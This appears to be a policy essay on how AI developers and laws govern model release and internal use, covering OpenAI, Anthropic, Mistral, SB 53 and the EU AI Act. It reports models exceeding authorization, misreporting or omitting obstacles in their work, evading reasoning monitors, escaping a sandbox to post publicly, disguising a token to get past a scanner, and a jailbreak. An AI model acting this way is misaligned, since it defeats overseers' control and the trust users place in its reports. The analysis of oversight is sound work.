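OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the plan in late September. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also described what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting back to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

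GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it gave up less often when a task became hard. Jain described this as a trade-off. A model that keeps trying to get around obstacles may also get around one that is there for a reason, such as a locked folder.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was stricter than its published capability thresholds alone required. The company had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber, and the thresholds do not measure conduct such as a model misreporting its work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. He has a point, since different managers could presumably have seen the same results and released the model.

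Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the problem while continuing to refine the underlying model. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, a model reconciling a company's accounts might be unable to open one of the files and not mention it, and the user would probably trust the wrong total. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for a user's "hardest projects", where such obstacles are most likely.

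This is uncomfortably close to one of the faults for which OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may now be much milder. Jain also complained that GPT-6.1 exceeded its authorization. If GPT-6.2 matches GPT-6 Astra in that respect, OpenAI has fixed an important part of the problem. But a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. A table with all three models' scores and the score required for release would show why GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed.

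The good results are less reassuring because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that both new models had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thought this solved only part of the problem, but at least OpenAI made the adjustment before launch, whereas it repaired GPT-5.3-Codex afterward.

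GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company at its High level for AI self-improvement. In a post the day after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. The 50-day gap is consistent with that, but is still short for a model with a new High classification.

### Anthropic's pause

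In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes this to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Anthropic is therefore acting on its old pledge in this case, although the pledge is no longer in its policy.

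The pause is narrower than some headlines implied and doesn't affect models already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Exame (2026), relaying an Axios report, wrote on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed individual safety measures but that neither had announced a general halt to releases.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. The company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security projects. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.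 Smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay as a business risk in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay presented it as a safety measure. But the commentary accepts that the prospectus is better evidence of a real delay than the essay is, because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement to investors.

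Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause is expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little.

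In the summer of 2022, Anthropic decided not to release the first Claude and kept testing it, giving up the chance to launch before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months later. Amodei told TIME he suspected the decision was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

In the November essay he also called for rules that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Anthropic removed a similar pledge from its own policy in February. A company may reasonably refuse to bind itself alone and still want a law that binds everyone. But until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

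Staff may still use a model that their company withholds from the public. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' discussions, and employees among them said some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never be released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

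## Internal use before the review is finished

Banks use most of their models only internally, so when US supervisors write in SR 26-2 that a bank generally validates a model before first using it, they mean use by the bank's own staff. AI developers have mostly timed their reviews to the public launch, when employees and automated agents may already have been using the model for weeks.

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. According to Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Security partners got a preview in April. A review finished just before the April preview or the June release would have come too late to stop anything the model did inside Anthropic in February.

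Models inside a company may also run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Yet they may have access to things few customers could offer, such as the company's own code and the systems it uses to train its next model.

According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, some people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere have discussed keeping the strongest future models for internal use only. Under that policy, a review tied to public launch would never happen.

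### OpenAI's long-running model

The most detailed account of a fault discovered during internal use is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods, and it was good enough to disprove a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, which then misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

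In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could get out and post there, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

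OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, since the model had found a better training method that the contestants were glad to use. But if the submission had contained a trade secret or a working cyberattack, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that the code rejoined when it ran, and told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

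OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log into other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it tried to kill every process it could on its machine. No safeguard stopped that command, which happened to time out.

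OpenAI then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This arrangement resembles a conditional approval more than an exception, because the company had run its existing tests, limited who could use the model and withdrawn access when something went wrong. But its account doesn't mention any conditions set in advance, such as which behaviour would trigger a pause.

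### Did the framework already cover internal use?

In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off and relied on a sealed test environment, but the environment was not sealed. A review before public launch could not have prevented this, because the unreleased model did the damage before it reached that stage.

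Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, reported on whether OpenAI had broken its own rules again. In February, OpenAI had argued that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model could not work independently for long periods. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models in the July attack reportedly worked alone for days, and essentially asked where the safeguards were now.

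Johnson and Nathan Calvin of Encode also thought the models had probably reached the Critical threshold, which would have required a halt to further development. Johnson acknowledged that this was debatable, since the threshold mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

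The critics are right that OpenAI could not reuse its February defence, but it could argue that the rule covers large-scale internal use, whereas the attack began in an evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company may therefore have had safeguards for the use its rule described while monitoring a dangerous test poorly. If so, OpenAI did not breach the rule as the critics claimed, though they were right about the danger.

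For a bank, the difference between testing and using a model is fairly clear, because testing a lending model on old data changes nobody's loan. But an AI agent with network access may do damage during a test, even if nobody uses its answers. A sensible rule would count a test as first use whenever the model could affect anything outside the test.

In a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states went further and demanded that the company stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. They relied mostly on press reports, and the letter is not a court order. Requiring proof of containment before such a test is reasonable. But a long halt would have had a serious drawback, because OpenAI was trying that same week to find out whether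 Astra had reached the Critical level.

### Checks before internal use and before training

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the runs it covers.

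Together, those two half-hours equal the time the long-running model took to find a way out of its sandbox. The alert may well come before a model gets out, but staff who take their full 30 minutes could be too late.

OpenAI also introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for Astra, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The word "broader" suggests that a smaller group could use the model before it passed. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, doesn't say how many users count as broad or what result the model needs to pass.

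Developers could also move the check earlier by writing a safety case before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and wrote that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe "from training or deploying" a system. It warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

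Before training, there is no finished model to test, so the argument has to rest on how well the company can contain and monitor the run, and on what smaller models have done. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of good behaviour. When it announced the hold, it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. Lehane has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

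Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would be close to the ECB's power over banks, which need permission to use their models for calculating capital requirements.

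In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but worries that a company could easily game them. He asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies might help, but he writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A regulator could also have trouble getting access to a model that exists only on the company's own computers.

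### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model quickly helps build a better one. METR had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

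The 14-day delay gives staff time to look for faults, but in the published accounts the new model becomes available for this work when the 14 days end, whether or not staff have finished looking. The delay would be a stronger control if it ended only after a specified set of tests, with 14 days as the minimum.

The wait also doesn't apply to a good deal of internal use. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, which is sensible because that work may uncover a fault. But as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. A tool that helps researchers find errors in training code, for example, could serve safety work or other development. The rule doesn't seem to cover employees who use the new model to write ordinary product software.

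The 14-day wait probably also has little effect on speed, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make their work 20% faster, they lose about three days of work at the old pace in 14 days (14 × 0.2 = 2.8). In a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days. The benefit of the shorter wait therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does during it.

### When early use is a form of testing

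OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some limited use has to be part of the review. Its own case supports this, since staff use helped reveal misbehavior by the long-running model that existing tests had missed, before wider access.

Companies can also use this argument to excuse too much. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected to OpenAI's account of "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. He thought the account inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was writing about public releases, but even fewer outsiders could supply that evidence when a model is used only inside a company.

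Banks can try out a model without relying on it. Tarn Bank, for example, could run T-12 alongside its old method for three months and keep the results out of its accounts. To get the same protection, an AI developer has to ignore the model's answers and also keep it away from the open internet, working passwords and anything that staff can't restore from a backup. The monitor has to work from the first session, unlike in the Hugging Face test, where OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The company should decide beforehand what would end the trial and who can stop it. It should also keep the model's work out of its products and its next model until the review is done, because using that work would mean relying on a model it claims only to be testing.

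The number of users matters too. Suppose N5, working as an agent, does something seriously wrong once in every 2,000 long sessions. If Northfell tests 300 sessions before anyone uses the model, it has an 86% chance of missing the fault. Northfell then lets 20 employees each run two sessions a day for ten working days. Those 400 sessions have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and a clean result would show only that N5 fails in fewer than about one session in 130.

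If Northfell instead gives N5 to 500 employees who each run four sessions a day, the fault will probably appear on the first day. It will occur about ten times in the same two weeks unless somebody stops it. Rare faults appear sooner in wide use because they happen more often. Northfell would do better to move from 20 users to 100 and then to 500, and to have somebody outside the product team read the logs before each increase.

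## What the law requires to be ready at release

Some steps that developers once only promised to take are now legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025), and developers have had to follow it since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California mainly requires a document at launch, while the EU also expects the developer to have finished assessing the risks.

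### California's launch-day report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition doesn't depend on how a model ranks, so a developer can't avoid the law by pointing out, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, that it sells a better model.

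A frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

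"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a checkpoint to red teamers is therefore not deployment, but giving it to 50 companies to find flaws in their own software probably is, even if the developer calls the release a preview. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger the report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

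A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report too. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides, so two companies could make the same change to a model and only one would need a new report. OpenAI's Pro versions are a hard case, because OpenAI could argue that extra computing power doesn't modify the model at all.

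### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must then follow that framework. The law doesn't list any tests that a model must pass, so the tests a developer must run depend on what its framework says. If Northfell's framework promises a cyber test before every launch, the law requires Northfell to run that test, but a rival with a vaguer framework can skip it.

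The law has no procedure for exceptions. The nearest substitute is changing the framework, which may be an option for a developer that can't finish a required test in time. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, the law would let Northfell drop the cyber test the day before a launch and explain the change four weeks later. Northfell still couldn't mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime, and the Attorney General might well challenge a change made for one launch.

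The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to large developers that publish no compliant report, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report a serious incident or fail to follow their own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish the basic report.

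The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no equivalent exception for a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, might therefore still owe a penalty.

Employees may be the most likely source of evidence, since outsiders can see that a report is missing but not that a test was skipped. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General.

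### The EU's assessment before launch

The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Providers must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory confirms its safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. It must also complete a full risk assessment before the release. In the assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't,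 it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

This is stricter than California's rule, because the assessment is required regardless of the company's framework. But the provider writes the criteria for an acceptable risk and applies them itself. A provider with lenient criteria could complete every required step and release a model that a more careful company would hold back.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatory also sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it places the model on the market. The code as published in July 2025 appears to let the provider delay this report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to cover the provider's reasons for going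 ahead and any material changes in the risks. A company planning to rely on this delay should check the current wording of Measure 7.7.

Those terms resemble a well-run bank exception, with a time limit, an interim document, and someone outside the company who judges whether the request is honest. The US bank supervisors' SR 26-2 has none of these for a model used before validation. The EU delay covers only the paperwork, though, so a provider can't use it to finish the assessment itself after launch.

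Signatories don't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This helps a developer that tested an early checkpoint and changed little afterward. The code's rule on relying on a different model's assessment is narrower. As published, it lets a provider skip the independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one for that risk. The older model must normally have passed the full process, although models already on the market when the code came out can also qualify. The new model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the provider must know of no difference between the models that would be likely to increase the risk.

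Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 wouldn't meet that standard by itself. These conditions also need checking against the current appendices before anyone relies on them.

Under the code's guidance, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the 20-day figure is guidance rather than a fixed waiting period, a faster evaluation isn't automatically a breach.

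### New York, Illinois and the four regimes compared

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so a developer that is ready for California will probably have most of what New York requires at launch. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. Their effect on launches will depend on whether the auditor reviews a model before release or looks back over the year's releases, since an audit after release can't stop a launch.

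| Regime | Test before release | Document at release | Safeguard before release | Procedure for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Public transparency report | Only if the developer's framework promises it | None |
| EU AI Act, through the code | Full risk assessment | Model report to the AI Office | Whatever makes the risk acceptable under the provider's criteria | Short delay for the report |
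| New York, RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably none |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No audit before 2028 | Probably a public report | Probably as in California | Probably none |

The last two rows are inferences from the general design of the laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both laws with SB 53 as transparency bills, but a developer should check the exact clauses.

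### A report that is ten days late

Suppose Northfell launches N6 on Monday 1 March 2027 and publishes its safety report on Thursday 11 March. Northfell has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU code. N6 is above both computing thresholds, and the company finished every test in February.

In California, Northfell is in breach from the first day, and publishing on 11 March doesn't cure the breach. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count a breach that lasts ten days. If the Attorney General counts it as one violation, Northfell would owe at most $1 million for it, or 0.05% of its revenue. If Northfell's framework also promised a full system card at launch, the company has broken that promise too, which could count as a separate violation.

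California requires only summaries, so Northfell could have avoided most of this with a few hours' work. A short page published on 1 March with the basic facts, the test results and the role of outside evaluators would have satisfied the law, and the full report could have followed ten days later.

In the EU, 11 March is eight business days after launch, which is within the limit of 15. Northfell is covered if it sent an interim report by launch day and the AI Office accepts that it acted in good faith. If it sent nothing by then, meeting the 15-day limit doesn't help. In New York, the result is probably the same as in California. In Illinois, there would be no audit yet, and an auditor in 2028 could only note a delay that had ended the year before.

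Now suppose that the cyber tests themselves took until 11 March. The EU's short delay no longer applies, because the assessment had to come before the release. In California, whether Northfell complied depends on its framework. If the framework promised the tests before launch, Northfell has broken it. If it promised nothing about their timing, Northfell could publish a report on 1 March saying that the cyber tests were unfinished and might still comply fully. A bank with an urgent need could do much the same under SR 26-2, but its supervisors would expect limits or closer monitoring until the work was done. SB 53 requires compensating controls like these only if the framework does.

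### Enforcement so far

The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers than California has. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Northfell, 3% would be $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

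California's Attorney General won't confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI, so the office's silence is weak evidence either way. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly anonymized reports on serious incidents and on reports from employees. Neither has to include the number of late or missing safety reports.

The US government's most forceful intervention in a release this year, the June export order against Anthropic, relied on a law written for another purpose. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how officials lifted that order and the limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within weeks, after informal negotiations. The paper cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of action less transparent and less stable than a statute. Such action is also hard to prepare for, since a developer can have every required document ready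 and still not know what would satisfy the government.

*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, says the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". This is a journalist's summary of the political response in Washington, and it doesn't rule out a confidential inquiry by California or EU authorities.

### Calls for mandatory testing

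In June 2026 Amodei called for qualified third parties to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder reported that he compared this system to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

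Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists testing and auditing among five principles for a federal law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the tests would be independent, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. SB 53 lets a developer launch and argue about its framework afterward, but under Amodei's plan a missing test could keep the model off the market, and the government would presumably decide whether to grant an exception.

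Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This implies testing, but Amodei's plan is more specific about who would do it.

Much of the machinery that both would need doesn't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's June proposal because it specified preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, California's requirement that developers publish a report could end before anyone was ready to run the federal tests.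 Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption and presents his five principles as a minimum.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can afford fixed costs, especially if they sell one family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. Suppose a mandatory test costs $5 million per model. That is 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, and 25% for a start-up earning $20 million.

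Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter raised a similar concern. They assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures based on capability.

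A revenue threshold such as California's $500 million would exempt the start-up in the example from most of the duties. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden. One possible reason is that large customers may ask every supplier for the same paperwork. Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because a small model that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and wrote that further legislation might be needed.

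Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain from rules they could already meet, and have an interest in shaping them. That is a good reason to let somebody else write the thresholds, but a weaker reason to leave testing voluntary, particularly if the rules apply only to a handful of companies with billions in revenue. Some critics think the proposals are too lenient. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, under which no test result would be good enough to allow a release.

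## Whether a release can be undone, and what a later review is worth

The European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The effect of such an order would depend mostly on who holds the model's weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off all users within hours, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### What rollback removes and what it leaves

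When a developer serves its own model, every request goes to computers the developer controls, so it can roll back a release by sending requests to an earlier version. To do this, it must have kept that version and enough hardware to run it. Rolling back also brings back the earlier version's faults.

Rolling back a faulty model stops it from giving new answers, but people still have the answers they received, and customers may have copied code it wrote into their products. If the model worked as an agent, its changes to other people's systems remain until somebody finds and reverses them. JPMorgan had a similar problem in 2012, when it went back to its old value-at-risk model but still held the positions it had built up while using the new one.

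Many customers use a model through another company's product, such as Amazon's cloud service or the programming tool GitHub Copilot. To withdraw the model, the developer has to ask each of these companies to remove it, and the withdrawal is complete only when the last one has done so.

A developer that has released downloadable weights can delete the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it, share it, or train it further to remove its refusals. A licence may forbid some of this, but it mainly deters people who worry about being sued. A closed model ends up in the same position if someone steals its weights.

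| Kind of release | What withdrawal removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Served by the developer | All new use | Past answers, copied code, agents' changes |
| Hosted by partners | New use, once every partner has acted | The same, plus any use while partners are acting |
| Downloadable weights | Official downloads | Every existing copy, which owners can alter |

### Mistral Large 4

In October 2026, a model release by the French company Mistral went from easily reversible to practically irreversible in just over three weeks. Mistral opened a preview of the model, Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", on 6 October. Customers sent their requests to Mistral's servers, so the company could have shut the preview down at any time.

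Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the public release date. Mistral put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral still met its promise to publish them by the end of the month.

Mistral used some of the time between the two dates for testing. Cybernews reported that it planned to give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a less restricted version before the release, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. This is a sensible use of a preview, because Mistral could still have acted on a bad result.

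But Mistral was also still training the model when the preview opened, in a run it described as "still in flight". *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that the published weights had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview. Mistral says this training improved the model's programming and defensive cybersecurity. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so tests of the preview may have understated what the final version could do.

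If the three weeks of extra training began when the preview opened, they ended on about 27 October, which left roughly two days to test the finished model. This is a rough inference, because Mistral may have started the extra training earlier or run short tests along the way. Even so, any thorough study by outsiders must have relied mostly on an earlier checkpoint.

According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment. He said Mistral had expected this and prevented it. A company that downloads the weights has to build its own containment.

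The same is true of other safeguards. Mistral reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests in three public tests, the highest rate among open models by its own count. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, the company also warns that the protections on its servers do not cover customers who run the model themselves. The refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral published it, and the licence allows further training, which could lower the rate even unintentionally.

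Mistral accepts that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly, news.at reported. Every example in the model's documentation uses eight graphics processors, which rules out most home computers, but an attacker with some money could rent the hardware.

Releasing the weights could still help defenders. Mistral says the preview solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of security challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. A hospital's security team might get more help from a model that does not refuse, and with its own copy it would not have to worry about someone abroad switching the model off. That worry was reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June.

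### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows how quickly a developer can act when it runs the model on its own servers and has the old version ready. OpenAI finished rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas, and people soon began posting examples.

OpenAI says it had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore needed about two days to recognise the fault and two more to remove it.

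OpenAI might have caught the fault before launch. Some of its testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' concerns.

Users lost very little from the rollback, since it returned them to a version they had been using the week before. But it could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. If someone had resigned because ChatGPT told him that quitting his job was a brilliant idea, he would still have been unemployed after the rollback.

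### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models.

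The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not say when the researchers made the discovery, so the three days between the release and the directive only roughly indicate how quickly anyone found the workaround.

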